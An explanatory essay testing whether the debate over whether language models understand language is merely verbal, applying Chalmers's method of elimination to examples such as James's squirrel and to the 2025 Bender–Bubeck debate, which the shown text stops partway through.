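# Is the argument over whether language models understand only about words? Testing it by removing the word "understand"

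## What the two sides say when they argue over understanding

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They answer questions, translate, write code and work through mathematics problems. Researchers, philosophers and journalists have argued for years over whether these programs understand language, and the field "remains deeply divided", according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Yet people on opposite sides often agree on how the programs work and on much of what they do. Some observers have therefore suspected that the dispute is verbal, meaning that it arises only because the parties disagree about what a word means. If so, the two sides could settle it by picking a definition. Otherwise, they disagree about some fact about the models, and it would be useful to know which fact.

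### What a language model is

Before a language model can process a text, a program splits it into tokens, which may be words, punctuation marks or meaningless fragments. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common method splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The model turns each of these into a vector, a long list of numbers that can be thought of as a sketch of what the token might mean. A stack of layers then adjusts each vector based on the text before it. The vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the piece of sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. The last layer produces the model's estimate of how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next.

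A language model is first trained only to predict the next token, and nobody programs in a grammar or a dictionary. Developers run enormous quantities of text through the model, most of it from the internet, and an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability.

Developers then train the model further on examples of instructions and good responses. Human raters score its answers, and another round of training favors the kind they prefer. "Reasoning" models also learn to write out long working before they answer. Many current models take in images, audio or video, which the system converts into tokens as it does text, and many can use tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code. The phrase "it just predicts the next word" still describes how a finished model produces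 text, one token at a time, but it leaves out much of what shaped the model. This matters later because some of the best-known arguments concern a system that has learned only from text.

### Imitation or competence

The linguist Emily Bender is the best-known person to deny that language models understand. In 2021, she and her colleagues coined the phrase "stochastic parrots" for these models ("stochastic" means governed by chance). Bender's *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions* (2026) quotes the original definition of a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms", guided by probabilities, "without any reference to meaning". In her view, if the output seems to make sense, it is because human readers cannot help making sense of text.

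Others deny something a little different. *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) quotes a 2022 essay in which Jacob Browning and the AI researcher Yann LeCun wrote that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence". But Browning and LeCun also called such systems "doomed to a shallow understanding", which grants them some understanding. Another scholar whom Mitchell and Krakauer cite holds that intelligence and agency "are the wrong categories" for these systems, which are more like a library or an encyclopedia than an agent. If so, it would be as odd to say that a language model fails to understand its text as to say that a library fails to understand its books.

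The deniers have evidence as well as definitions. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a test in which a model reads a short argument and picks which of two statements is consistent with it. In one item, the argument is that felons should be allowed to vote, even someone who stole a car at 17, and the model must choose between "Grand theft auto is a felony" and "Grand theft auto is not a felony". BERT, an early language model, scored close to human level. Researchers then found that words like "not" helped predict the right answer. When they altered the test so that this cue no longer worked, BERT's score fell to roughly chance. BERT is tiny by present standards, and its failure on one test is weak evidence about the models of 2026. But Mitchell and Krakauer have a more general worry that a much larger model could exploit correlations too subtle for any human to notice, so a high score might never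 settle whether it understands.

The most prominent voice on the other side is Geoffrey Hinton, who received the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. R&D World quotes him as saying that "we understand language in much the same way as these large language models". Hinton built a small language model in 1985 as a theory of how people learn what words mean. Its large descendants use a many-layered network to predict the next word from features of the words around it, and Hinton thinks this makes them more than autocomplete. In a book excerpt about Hinton in Fortune (2026), the journalist Robert Wright makes the same case by pointing out that training to predict words left the models with a system for representing what words mean. Hinton remarked as early as 2018 that such a system has a lot of linguistic knowledge that no person put there.

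Keller and Eisenmann answer the objection that a language model "only predicts" by arguing that a simple goal can produce complicated machinery. Evolution selects for little beyond survival and reproduction, yet it produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds. They also cite work that traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model first arrives at Texas, and from Texas it arrives at Austin. Keller and Eisenmann conclude only that it would be premature to dismiss the possibility of understanding, which is a weaker claim than Hinton's.

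The two positions conflict less than one would expect. Those who deny that language models understand argue from where the models' abilities came from, which is patterns in text, while those who say models do understand argue from what those abilities now are. A person could accept both premises and still have to decide whether to say "understands".

### What researchers said in a survey

In May and June 2022, some months before ChatGPT appeared, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). The survey asked whether they agreed that a text-generating model that learned from nothing but text could, with enough data and computing power, come to understand human language "in some non-trivial sense". Among those who took a side, 51% agreed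 and 49% disagreed.

Mitchell and Krakauer, among others, attribute this result to the 480 people who completed the survey, but the percentages cover only the 327 who had recently co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues, and among those only the ones who took a side. The sample also leaned American, with 58% of respondents in the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the field's main professional association. Since 61% of the Americans agreed and only 31% of the Europeans did, a more representative sample would probably have produced a figure lower than 51%.

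The statement is about what some possible model could do, not about any model that existed in 2022. Michael and colleagues deliberately left open what "in some non-trivial sense" meant. They didn't define "understand" because they thought any definition would beg the question or put some people off, and they told respondents to answer according to how they thought the community should use the word. The answers therefore partly reflected opinions about usage. Two researchers with identical expectations about future models could have given opposite answers, and two who both agreed with the statement may have meant entirely different things by "understand". Many respondents complained that they would have preferred a definition, though only 3 to 5% marked any of the questions on this topic as ill-posed.

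Two companion items suggest what respondents had in mind. Agreement rose to 67% when the imagined model also had access to images or sensor data, so access to something besides text changed the answer for a fair number of respondents. Only 36% thought that text-based tests could, even in principle, measure how well a model understands. Some respondents must therefore have believed that a model could gain understanding from text but that no written test could measure it.

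No later survey seems to have repeated the item. The closest ones asked about knowledge and intelligence instead. In *Defining Knowledge* (2024), 54% of philosophers said that language models do not know things and 11% said that they do. Among computer scientists, 31% said that they do not and 34% said that they do. Asked whether such models could know things in theory, 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists said yes. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025) found that about 71% of researchers did not consider current systems intelligent, though among students about 56% did. The gap between philosophers and computer scientists may reflect different definitions, since philosophers have spent a long time making the definition of "know" stricter, but it may also reflect different beliefs about what the models can do. The percentages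 cannot separate the two explanations.

### Four things a speaker may have in mind

Someone who says that a model does or does not understand may mean that it does or does not generalize, which is to succeed on cases that differ from those in its training data. BERT failed to generalize when its score collapsed on the altered test. A model would be generalizing if it correctly solved a problem unlike anything in its training text.

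Or the speaker may mean grounding, the connection between a system's symbols or internal states and the things they are about. Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of "tickle", a word that people connect with a sensation but that a model trained only on text can connect only with other words.

A third candidate is internal representation, a state inside a model that carries information about something and that the model uses to produce its output. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) refers to this when it contrasts reliance on "superficial statistics" with internal structures rich enough to be compared with human understanding.

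Finally, there is phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. A system has it if there is something it is like to be that system. A model could conceivably do everything on a list of intellectual tasks without having it.

People who agree that language models understand don't always agree on whether to claim that they have subjective experience. At a public event in Toronto in June 2025, described in the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week*, Hinton argued for both claims. Nick Frosst, a former student of his and a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, instead placed the models somewhere between a rock and a tree. In *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, Masley (2026) agrees with Hinton that models understand but declines to claim that they have phenomenal consciousness. A critic who refuted the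 claim about experience would therefore have answered Hinton but not Masley.

People can also share a meaning of "understand" and still give different answers. In Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), the Harvard researcher Keyon Vafa treats understanding as having a reliable and consistent model of the world, and finds current language models lacking. *Does AI Understand the World?*, a letter to readers from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also bases its answer on models of the world, but concludes that language models do understand it to some extent. These two conclusions may be compatible. If they are not, the disagreement is about what is inside the language models, and a shared definition would not settle it.

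### The suspicion that it is only about words

The suspicion that this argument is only about words is older than language models. In a 1984 keynote address, *The threats to computing science*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra dismissed the question of whether machines can think as "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim" (quoted in Mind Hacks, *Dijkstra on thinking machines*, 2005). We know what a submarine does in the water, so whether to call it swimming is a question about English, and engineers can do their work without answering it.

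The linguist Noam Chomsky makes the point more explicitly in a passage reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise. He compares asking whether a computer plays chess or translates Chinese to asking whether an airplane or an Olympic long jumper flies. He calls these "questions of decision, not fact", meaning that speakers decide whether to extend an ordinary word to a new case.

*Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* (2026) likewise says that whether language models truly understand "all depends on the criteria defining understanding", and Nonzero's recent *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* says the answer depends largely on the definition. By contrast, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a 2026 survey article, traces the disputes to deep philosophical disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, which sounds like more than a difference over usage.

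The comparison with submarines works because nobody disputes the facts about submarines. People do dispute some of the facts about language models, including how far their abilities reach and what goes on inside them, so Dijkstra's and Chomsky's diagnosis may fit some arguments about understanding but not others.

A short post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *Whether LLMs "understand" anything is mostly a terminological dispute*, goes a step further than either of them by listing what people might mean. Its author thinks that most discussions run together four claims about a model and some given thing:

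1. The model's weights encode a representation of the thing, in the form of an algorithm.
2. The weights encode a much more general reasoning ability, strong enough to model many unrelated things, this one included.
3. The model has that general ability and also some distinction between its map of the world and the world itself.
4. The model has that general ability in a form that resembles slow, deliberate human reasoning.

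The author considered the first claim obviously true, given small networks in which researchers had found such algorithms, and would not have bet against the second. The third and fourth had not yet come about, in the author's opinion, and people who deny understanding probably have one of those in mind. A commenter disagreed, replying that the third was already emerging and that methods for making a model check and branch its reasoning already imitated the fourth. (Training for step-by-step reasoning has since become common, which makes the author's guess about the fourth look dated.)

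That exchange counts against the post's title. After the author had split the word into four claims, the two of them still disagreed about the third and fourth, and that disagreement was about models rather than the word. The list also leaves out phenomenal consciousness and has no clear place for grounding. The author acknowledges that the post is speculation about what other people mean, "without having done any checking to validate" it.

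Dijkstra and Chomsky didn't do this kind of checking either. Calling a quarrel verbal means claiming that the people in it would have nothing left to argue about if they stopped using the word. That claim could be false of Bender and Hinton even if it is true of two strangers on a forum.

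## How the method of elimination tests a dispute

The best-known example of a dispute over only a word is about a squirrel. In *What Pragmatism Means* (1907), the American philosopher William James recalls returning from a walk on a camping trip to find his companions arguing fiercely. They had imagined a squirrel clinging to a tree trunk and a man on the other side who hurries round the tree to see it. The squirrel moves just as fast, so the trunk always stays between them and the man never sees it. The man certainly goes round the tree, but the campers disagreed about whether he also goes round the squirrel.

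The campers had split evenly, and each side wanted James to give it a majority. He told them the answer depended on what they meant by "go round". The man does go round the squirrel if that means passing from the north of it to the east, the south and then the west. He doesn't if it means being in front of the squirrel, then on its right, behind it and on its left, because the squirrel keeps its belly turned toward him. Most of the campers accepted this. One or two called it a "shuffling evasion" and said they had meant plain English "round", much as some people would insist that "understand" names something no rephrasing can capture.

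### What makes a dispute verbal

The campers all agreed about where the man and the squirrel were at every moment. In his 2011 article *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers builds a definition on cases like this one. Suppose one person asserts a sentence S and another rejects it. Their dispute is verbal if they disagree about the meaning of some expression T in S, and the dispute over S arises wholly because of that disagreement. It is partly verbal if it arises from disagreements about both the word and the facts. It is substantive if it doesn't rest on a disagreement about the word.

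People can have a verbal dispute without being able to define the word they are arguing about. Ishmael, the narrator of *Moby-Dick*, says the whale is a fish, then lists its lungs and warm blood as differences from other fish. He and the naturalist Linnaeus, who said whales are not fish, could agree on every fact of whale anatomy, even if neither had a precise definition of "fish". This matters because hardly anyone in the argument over language models defines "understand".

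A dispute can be verbal even when one side is wrong about what the word means. In Chalmers's lecture slides, *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, one person says "I am flying", and another objects that he isn't propelling himself through the air. The first replies that flying doesn't require that. If both mean by "fly" whatever English speakers mean by it, one of them is mistaken about English. But they agree about what is happening in the air, and learning the correct usage would end the argument. Similarly, even if English had a firm rule about whether language models "understand", and one side had the rule right, the dispute would still be verbal if they disagreed only about the rule.

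Whether a dispute is verbal depends on who is disputing and what they already agree on, as well as on the sentence in dispute. If the campers had agreed that the man circled some animal, but half of them thought it was a mouse, they could have had a substantive dispute over the same words, "the man goes round the squirrel". Chalmers therefore does not think that a question can be verbal in itself.

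Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, points out that if a dispute is merely verbal, the right response is to declare it over. That would be a bad mistake if the parties disagreed about something real and had only failed to state it clearly.

### Barring the word

James settled the squirrel question by noticing two meanings and spelling them out. This is difficult when people can't say what they mean by a word, and it is often unclear whether two speakers mean the same thing in the first place. Chalmers therefore proposes a test that doesn't require anyone to analyze the word. He calls it the method of elimination. For a dispute over S that may be verbal because of T, it has three steps:

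1. Bar the parties from using T.
2. Look for a sentence S′ that does not contain T, such that the parties disagree nonverbally over S′ and their disagreement over S′ is part of the dispute over S.
3. Read off the result. If the search turns up such a sentence, the parties were arguing about more than a word, or at least they have a substantive dispute somewhere in the vicinity. If it turns up nothing, their dispute is wholly verbal, unless they have simply run out of words.

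One of Chalmers's examples is the dispute over whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer. Without the word "murderer", people could still disagree about whether he attacked his ex-wife with a knife, so their dispute was not just about the word. In the dispute over whether Pluto is a planet, however, it is hard to find anything about Pluto itself that astronomers still disagree on once they stop using "planet".

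People who disagree about one thing usually disagree about others, so it matters which disagreements are part of the original dispute. Two people arguing over whether a language model understands French may also disagree about whether its maker will go bankrupt, but that has no bearing on the argument. On Chalmers's test, a disagreement over S′ is part of the dispute over S only if reasonable parties who came to agree that S′ is true would also agree that S is true, and if they came to agree that S′ is false, would also agree that S is false. S′ only has to capture some aspect of what the parties were arguing about, and doesn't have to be a definition or paraphrase of S.

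Chalmers adds a condition, because some sentences pass the check for the wrong reason. Suppose two people let the president of the astronomical society decide what "planet" means. They know what a certain astronomer thinks about Pluto, but they disagree about whether she is the president. Finding out could settle whether they call Pluto a planet, but only by settling what the word means. Chalmers therefore rules out any S′ whose link to S depends on a question about the word's meaning. In the argument over language models, this excludes sentences such as "Engineers should use words the way the public does", however strongly people disagree about them.

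S′ may contain another contested word. For example, someone barred from saying that a model "understands" a sentence may say that it "knows what the sentence means", which does little to resolve the dispute. Chalmers's remedy is to repeat the test and bar the new word too. Barring the undisputed synonyms of T at the outset saves time, but people sometimes disagree about which words are synonyms, and the original dispute can then return as a dispute about synonyms.

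Chalmers presents the method as a way of using clear cases to decide unclear ones. It can't define a verbal dispute or be applied mechanically, because its second step requires people to already be able to recognize a nonverbal disagreement. A failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one, since the people searching may not have thought of the right sentence.

### The same sentence in dispute between different philosophers

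Chalmers's most useful illustration is the argument over free will. Compatibilists say free will is compatible with determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Incompatibilists say it isn't. The two sides have argued for centuries, and people have often accused them of meaning different things by "free will".

If a compatibilist and an incompatibilist can't use the term "free will", they may still disagree about whether anyone could be morally responsible in a deterministic world, and that disagreement may be what drove their original dispute. Chalmers suggests that this might be true of P. F. Strawson and Galen Strawson. Another pair might agree that determinism leaves room for some degree of moral responsibility but rules out a higher degree, the kind that would make people deserve punishment as retribution. If they also agree on everything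 else of this kind, they disagree only about whether the term "free will" requires the higher degree. Chalmers suggests J. J. C. Smart and Derk Pereboom as a possible example. He thinks the underlying disagreement between John Fischer and Peter van Inwagen is more about whether a person in a deterministic world could have done otherwise.

So the dispute over "free will is compatible with determinism" may be substantive between the two Strawsons and verbal between Smart and Pereboom. Anyone who says that the free will debate is verbal, or that it isn't, has to specify whose debate they mean. The same is true of the debate over "language models understand language".

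One version of the method, which Chalmers calls the subscript gambit, suits disputes in which each side offers its own account of what something is. Suppose one person says that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another says that it is the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. They stop using the word "freedom", call these abilities freedom₁ and freedom₂, and look for disagreements about them. They might disagree over whether moral responsibility requires freedom₂, or over whether freedom₁ is what people truly value. Either disagreement would be clearer than the original one. But they might instead agree that freedom₁ is somewhat valuable and brings a weaker sort of responsibility, that freedom₂ would be more valuable, and on every other question about the two abilities. In that case, they disagreed only about which ability should be called "freedom".

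They may object that they still disagree about which of the two is really freedom. Chalmers replies that for most words this is a question about how a community uses the word, or which concept people ordinarily have in mind, and that linguists and psychologists can investigate both. He makes an exception for a few very basic concepts.

### Why a surviving disagreement may not be the cause

When the parties find a suitable S′, they have found something worth arguing about, but they have not quite shown that their original dispute was about that. Chalmers explains why using letters for the propositions, but an example about a bridge is enough to explain it.

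Suppose Jo says that a bridge is safe and Mo says that it isn't. Jo means by "safe" that the bridge will hold a car, while Mo means that it will hold a truck. Both believe that it will hold a car but not a truck, so their dispute is wholly verbal. But they also disagree about whether workers reinforced the bridge last year. Jo thinks they did, and that the bridge wouldn't hold even a car otherwise. Mo thinks they didn't, and that it would hold a truck if they had.

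The sentence "Workers reinforced the bridge last year" passes the two-part check. If Jo and Mo came to agree that it is true, Mo would decide that the bridge can hold a truck and would start calling it safe. If they came to agree that it is false, Jo would decide that the bridge can't hold a car and would stop calling it safe. Either way, they would end up agreeing on whether to call the bridge safe. But they disagreed over "safe" because they meant different things by it, not because of their disagreement over the reinforcement.

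Chalmers doesn't expect many such cases, because they require people to disagree about both a fact and what that fact would show. He isn't much troubled by them either, since Jo and Mo would do better to talk about the reinforcement anyway. But because such cases are possible, one can't conclude that the original dispute was substantive without some evidence that the parties meant roughly the same thing by the word. If they didn't, the dispute may have been partly verbal or, as with the bridge, entirely verbal.

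### When the words run out

Chalmers allows one exception to the rule that a dispute is verbal if no S′ exists. The exception is vocabulary exhaustion, in which a real disagreement looks verbal because the speakers have no other words to express it. For example, speakers of a language whose only predicate is "tall" could have a real disagreement about someone's height, but they could say nothing about it if a philosopher barred that word.

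Chalmers thinks something similar can happen in English, although its vocabulary is far larger. Suppose a follower of Kant thinks acts are right because they fit certain duties, and a consequentialist thinks they are right because of their results. If they cannot use "right", they can argue about what people "ought" to do. If they cannot use "ought" either, they can try other moral words, but eventually these run out. By then the two may agree about every nonmoral feature of an act and still disagree about whether to do it. Most people would not conclude that the disagreement was about words. The two have reached what Chalmers calls a bedrock concept, one so basic that nobody can restate disputes involving it in more basic terms.

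Chalmers's other main example is whether mice are conscious. Without the word "conscious", people can still ask whether mice have experiences, or whether there is something it is like to be a mouse, but these only restate the question. He therefore counts phenomenal consciousness as bedrock. This matters for any dispute over understanding that turns out to be about whether a machine has experiences.

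Chalmers says that people are only rarely justified in calling a word bedrock, though someone losing an argument could say it of any word. If two people agree on everything about an object that can be stated without "car" or its synonyms, and still disagree about whether it is a car, nobody would suspect that they had missed a deep fact about cars. His candidates for bedrock include certain moral concepts, some concepts from logic, the concept of a law of nature and perhaps the concept of explanation. He offers no sure way to identify bedrock concepts. If a concept keeps appearing in analyses of other concepts and resists analysis itself, that is some evidence that it is bedrock, but philosophers may just not have found the right analysis yet.

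Philosophers disagree about the list, too. Chalmers notes that Daniel Dennett thinks no question about a creature's consciousness remains once we know what it can discriminate and report, and what it can think about its own thoughts. On Dennett's view, two people who agreed on all of that and still argued about whether mice are conscious would be arguing about a word. Chalmers also expects some philosophers to add intentional states, which are states of mind about something, such as a belief about Paris. Understanding a sentence is arguably an intentional state, so a person who denies that language models understand could say that the concept of understanding is bedrock. The method can't settle whether that claim is true, and at most can show that someone has to defend it.

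### Earlier versions in computing

Computer scientists were replacing troublesome words long before Chalmers wrote his article. The mathematician Alan Turing began *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) with the question "Can machines think?" He reasoned that if the answer depended on how people commonly use "machine" and "think", finding it would require a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd. He almost immediately replaced the question with one about a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing asked whether interrogators would be wrong just as often if a machine took the man's place.

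This question can be asked without using or defining the word "think". Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes of questions. He believed the original question was "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

But by Chalmers's standard, the question about the game is not always part of the dispute about thinking. Someone who believes a machine could win by mimicry, without thinking, would not change sides on learning that a machine had won. In a dispute between that person and Turing, "A computer could do well at the game" therefore fails the first half of the check. Turing saw this difficulty and wrote that "opinions will differ as to the appropriateness of the substitution". He chose the replacement himself, but the method of elimination requires a sentence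 that matters to both parties.

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott applied the idea to his own colleagues' work. AI researchers liked to give parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL, which he called "wishful mnemonics". *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his argument that a researcher who names the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND is begging the question. McDermott says the researcher should instead call it G0034 and see whether he can convince himself or anyone else that G0034 "implements some part of understanding".

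*Truly Part of You*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, recounts a similar example of McDermott's. A program might record that happiness is a state of mind by linking the symbols HAPPINESS and STATE-OF-MIND. If STATE-OF-MIND is renamed G1073, the program records only that happiness is a G1073. The program runs just as before, but a reader no longer has any reason to think it contains knowledge about minds.

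McDermott's advice is for a single researcher who might fool himself, while Chalmers's method is mainly for two people in a dispute, though Chalmers notes that it can also clarify one person's claim. McDermott also keeps the word "understanding" as the standard that G0034 has to meet, and he doesn't say how to tell whether G0034 has met it. His test is useful because it removes what only looked like evidence, but it doesn't settle what the evidence should be.

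Mitchell applies the same criticism to the names of tests. One widely used set of language tasks is called the General Language Understanding Evaluation. When the best programs outscored people on tests of this sort, journalists wrote headlines saying that AI had outperformed humans at understanding language. Without the word "understand," they could have reported only that the programs answered more of these particular questions correctly than the people hired for comparison. Both sides could accept that and then argue about generalization, meaning whether the programs would do as well on different questions.

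Yudkowsky published the version closest to Chalmers's in 2008, three years before Chalmers's article. Yudkowsky's *Taboo Your Words* takes its name from a party game in which players must get a partner to guess a word without saying it or several related words. Two characters, Albert and Barry, disagree about whether a tree that falls in a deserted forest makes a sound. When they may not say "sound", Albert says that the tree causes acoustic vibrations and Barry says that it causes no auditory experiences, and they find that they don't disagree. Yudkowsky also describes the opposite surprise. Ask a group of futurists whether artificial intelligence will arrive within thirty years, and many will happily agree that it will. Bar the phrase, along with "computers" and "think", and they may turn out to expect quite different things. (The LessWrong post that divided "understand" into four claims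 links to this essay.)

Yudkowsky bars more words than Chalmers does. For free will, he would also remove "choose", "act", "decide", "determined" and "responsible". This would rule out the sentence about moral responsibility that Chalmers uses to find a real disagreement, and the parties would have to try again without those words. He differs more deeply from Chalmers in advising people to describe "outward observables and interior mechanisms". If Barry may not say "auditory experience" either, Yudkowsky has him describe processing in the human brain that takes in sound frequencies over time. For someone who agrees with Dennett, that description leaves nothing out. But if phenomenal consciousness is bedrock, as Chalmers thinks, Barry is now describing the brain instead of experience. A strict enough ban can make a real disagreement disappear, so the parties need to record which words they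 gave up and when.

### The record of a test

For a published quarrel, nobody can make the two sides sit down and answer hypothetical questions. Someone has to work out from their writings what each would say without the word. To make that reasoning easy to check, it helps to write down the same six things about every dispute:

1. The parties, and the sentence that one asserts and the other denies.
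2. The facts on which they already agree.
3. The barred words.
4. The residual disagreements, which are sentences free of the barred words that the parties still dispute and that were part of the original dispute.
5. A second round, if a residual disagreement depends on another contested word.
6. The verdict: verbal, partly verbal or substantive, and if there is a real disagreement, what it is about.

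This form of the test is an addition to Chalmers's method, as are most of the verdicts on language models in the following sections. Those verdicts are inferences from what the parties have written, and the parties might reject them. A few writers have carried out part of the test on their own disputes, and the report credits them.

A made-up example shows how the record works. Ana and Ben have been trying out a language model and disagree about whether it understands the phrase "heavier than".

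| Entry | Ana and Ben |
|---|---|
| Parties and sentence | Ana asserts "This model understands 'heavier than'." Ben denies it. |
| Agreed facts | The model learned from text alone. Ana and Ben asked it which of two household objects weighs more, and it was right about 196 pairs out of 200. It has never lifted anything. |
| Barred words | "Understand", "comprehend", "grasp", "know what it means" |
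| Residual disagreement, as first stated | Ben says that the model has no concept of weight. Ana says that it has one. |
| Second round | They bar "concept" too. Ben now says that the model has only picked up which things people describe as heavy, and that it will fail with objects it has never read about. Ana says that it will succeed. |
| Verdict | Substantive. They disagree about generalization. |

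The second round was necessary because Ben could have been using "has no concept of weight" as another way of saying "doesn't understand". His prediction about unfamiliar objects is much easier to test. Ana can make up ten objects and tell the model that a dax is heavier than a wug, a wug is heavier than a blick, and so on down the chain. Then she can ask about pairs she never compared directly. Their S′ is "The model will nearly always say correctly which of two objects in the chain is heavier".

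To see whether this is part of their dispute, one asks each of them what would change their mind. Ben says that if the model could do it, he would agree that it understands the phrase. Ana says that if it couldn't, she would admit that it had only memorized facts about bricks and pillows. So the sentence passes both halves of the check. Neither of them would be changing their mind about English, and their answers suggest that they meant much the same thing by "understand" all along, so this isn't like the case of the bridge. They can settle the matter in an afternoon. (Ben would very likely lose if they used one of the leading models of 2026.)

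The verdict would be different if Ben had given different answers. Suppose he says he fully expects the model to get the chain right, but that it still wouldn't understand "heavier than" because it has never felt the weight of anything. Ana never thought it had. They can now try the subscript gambit, using "understand₁" to mean drawing the right conclusions about which things are heavier, and "understand₂" to mean doing that and also having felt things' weight. If Ana and Ben agree that the model understands₁ the phrase but doesn't understand₂ it, and they can find nothing further to disagree about, their dispute was verbal.

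But they should keep looking for a while before they accept that. Ben may think that a system that has never held anything will make mistakes a person wouldn't, perhaps about whether a bucket of wet sand would be too heavy for a child to carry upstairs. If Ana expects no such mistakes, they have a real disagreement, though it may not be the one they started with. If Ben would still deny that the model understands "heavier than" even if it made no mistakes about sand, buckets or anything else, then the mistakes were never his reason for denying it.

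He might also give both reasons, predicting that the model will fail on the chain of invented objects and adding that even if it succeeded, he would want it to have felt a weight. His dispute with Ana would then be partly verbal, because the experiment would settle whether his prediction was right but they would still disagree over the word.

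## Two public debates in 2025: Bender and Bubeck, LeCun and Brown

On 25 March 2025, the Computer History Museum in Mountain View, California, asked Emily Bender and Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, whether language models really understand or just mimic their training data. In December, Pioneer Works, an arts and science center in New York, released an episode of its series *Scientific Controversies* in which the center's director of sciences, Janna Levin, asked Yann LeCun and Adam Brown whether the models understand. Brown is a physicist who leads a group working on Gemini, Google DeepMind's language model, according to Pioneer Works' *Do LLMs Understand?* (2025). LeCun had recently announced that he was leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist to start a company.

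Nobody seems to have pressed any of the four on what would change their minds, so one has to infer it from what they said.

### Bender and Bubeck

Bubeck is the lead author of an influential 2023 paper, "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", and the Computer History Museum presented his debate with Bender as parrots against sparks. According to the museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), Bender argued that people who understand language use much more than words, including context and cues from the speaker, while a language model learns only from the form of the words. She repeated that a chatbot makes sense only because we make sense of it. Bubeck replied that "understanding is in the eye of the beholder", and that the only way to judge it is to question a system and see how deep it can go. By the end he was calling the models both parrot and spark.

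Bender and Bubeck agreed on more than the debate's billing suggests. Neither thinks that a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, can show that a model understands. Both dislike the term "AI". Bender prefers "automation", and Bubeck thinks the models are intelligent but not in the way people are. Both see a problem with treating chatbots as if they were human, though Bender put this more strongly. She also accepts that patterns among words carry some information about meaning. In lecture slides, Bender (2024) notes that words with similar distributions in text tend to have similar meanings, but adds that what a language model captures is "nothing like understanding".

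Now bar "understand", "comprehend", "make sense of", "intelligent" and "mind". At least four sentences remain that Bender and Bubeck would probably still dispute:

1. When a chatbot's reply fits the situation, nothing inside the model except patterns among words helped to make it fit.
2. Language models solve problems that are unlike anything in their training data.
3. Someone who questions a model at length can learn how it will do on tasks that nobody has tried.
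4. Schools, hospitals and courts are better off with no text than with text from a chatbot.

Under Chalmers's test, a sentence is part of the original dispute only if settling whether it is true or false would, either way, lead both debaters to agree on whether language models understand.

Part of Bender's claim about the listener is hardly controversial. Fair Observer's *Outside The Box* quotes her as saying that we are "imagining a mind behind the text", and people do this readily, even with horoscopes. But they also do it when they read a letter from a friend, who did mean something by it. The reader's contribution therefore can't show that the writer contributed nothing, so Bender's argument depends on the stronger claim that meaning comes only from the listener.

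That stronger claim is harder to defend when no reader is involved. If a model writes a program to sort a list, running the program shows whether it works. A reader's generous interpretation can't explain why such programs so often work. Bender could answer that the training text contained many similar programs, but that is a different explanation, about where the model's answers come from.

Bubeck's remark about the beholder sounds like Bender's about the listener, although they were on opposite sides. If he meant that a model understands whenever its user thinks it does, then Bender, who thinks it doesn't, cannot be wrong, and they have no factual disagreement. But he said that one has to probe a system to see how deep it can go, which assumes that it has a depth a careless questioner could misjudge. Bubeck also suggested asking whether the chatbot helped *you* understand something. Like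 Turing's game, this substitute question wouldn't persuade the other side, because a textbook can help people understand things too.

**Hidden training data.** Bender said that it is an extraordinary claim that language models understand, and that developers must not hide the data needed to check it. Without that data, a good answer may show only how closely the model follows its training text. In an online discussion, *The Great Chatbot Debate* (2025), one viewer was surprised at how informal Bubeck's evidence was. The viewer's summary was that Bubeck had tried things he was pretty sure weren't in the training set, and they had worked. Bender had the stronger argument here, because being "pretty sure" is weak evidence about trillions of words that outsiders cannot search.

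But opening the data would settle the dispute in only one direction. If it turned out that the models succeeded only on near copies of their training examples, Bubeck would have lost his main evidence. If it turned out that they also solved problems unlike any in the data, Bender could still say that a system had recombined word forms in a new way without connecting them to anything. (AI systems have since proved theorems that had been open for decades, and nobody could have put those proofs in the training data. Bender's answer is still no.)

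Another comment in the discussion suggests what Bender might accept instead. A viewer recalled her saying that a person who sees a parrot along with a foreign word for it could work out what the word refers to, and that a model couldn't. This is a prediction about what models can do. A model that accepts only text can't be shown a parrot. But if this was Bender's test, current models that accept images pass it, because they can learn a made-up word for something in a picture and use it again.

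The same viewer thought Bender seemed willing to say that home assistants understand. This is only one person's impression, but it would make sense of her position. A simple voice assistant can do very little, but when someone says "turn off the lamp", the lamp goes off, so the assistant connects the words to something besides other words.

The subscript gambit separates two senses of "understand" here. "Understand₁" means connecting words to things outside language, and "understand₂" means giving answers that hold up under long and varied questioning. The voice assistant understands₁ a few commands and understands₂ almost nothing. A good chatbot understands₂ a great deal. Bender and Bubeck could agree on all of this while she still said "no" and he still said "to some extent".

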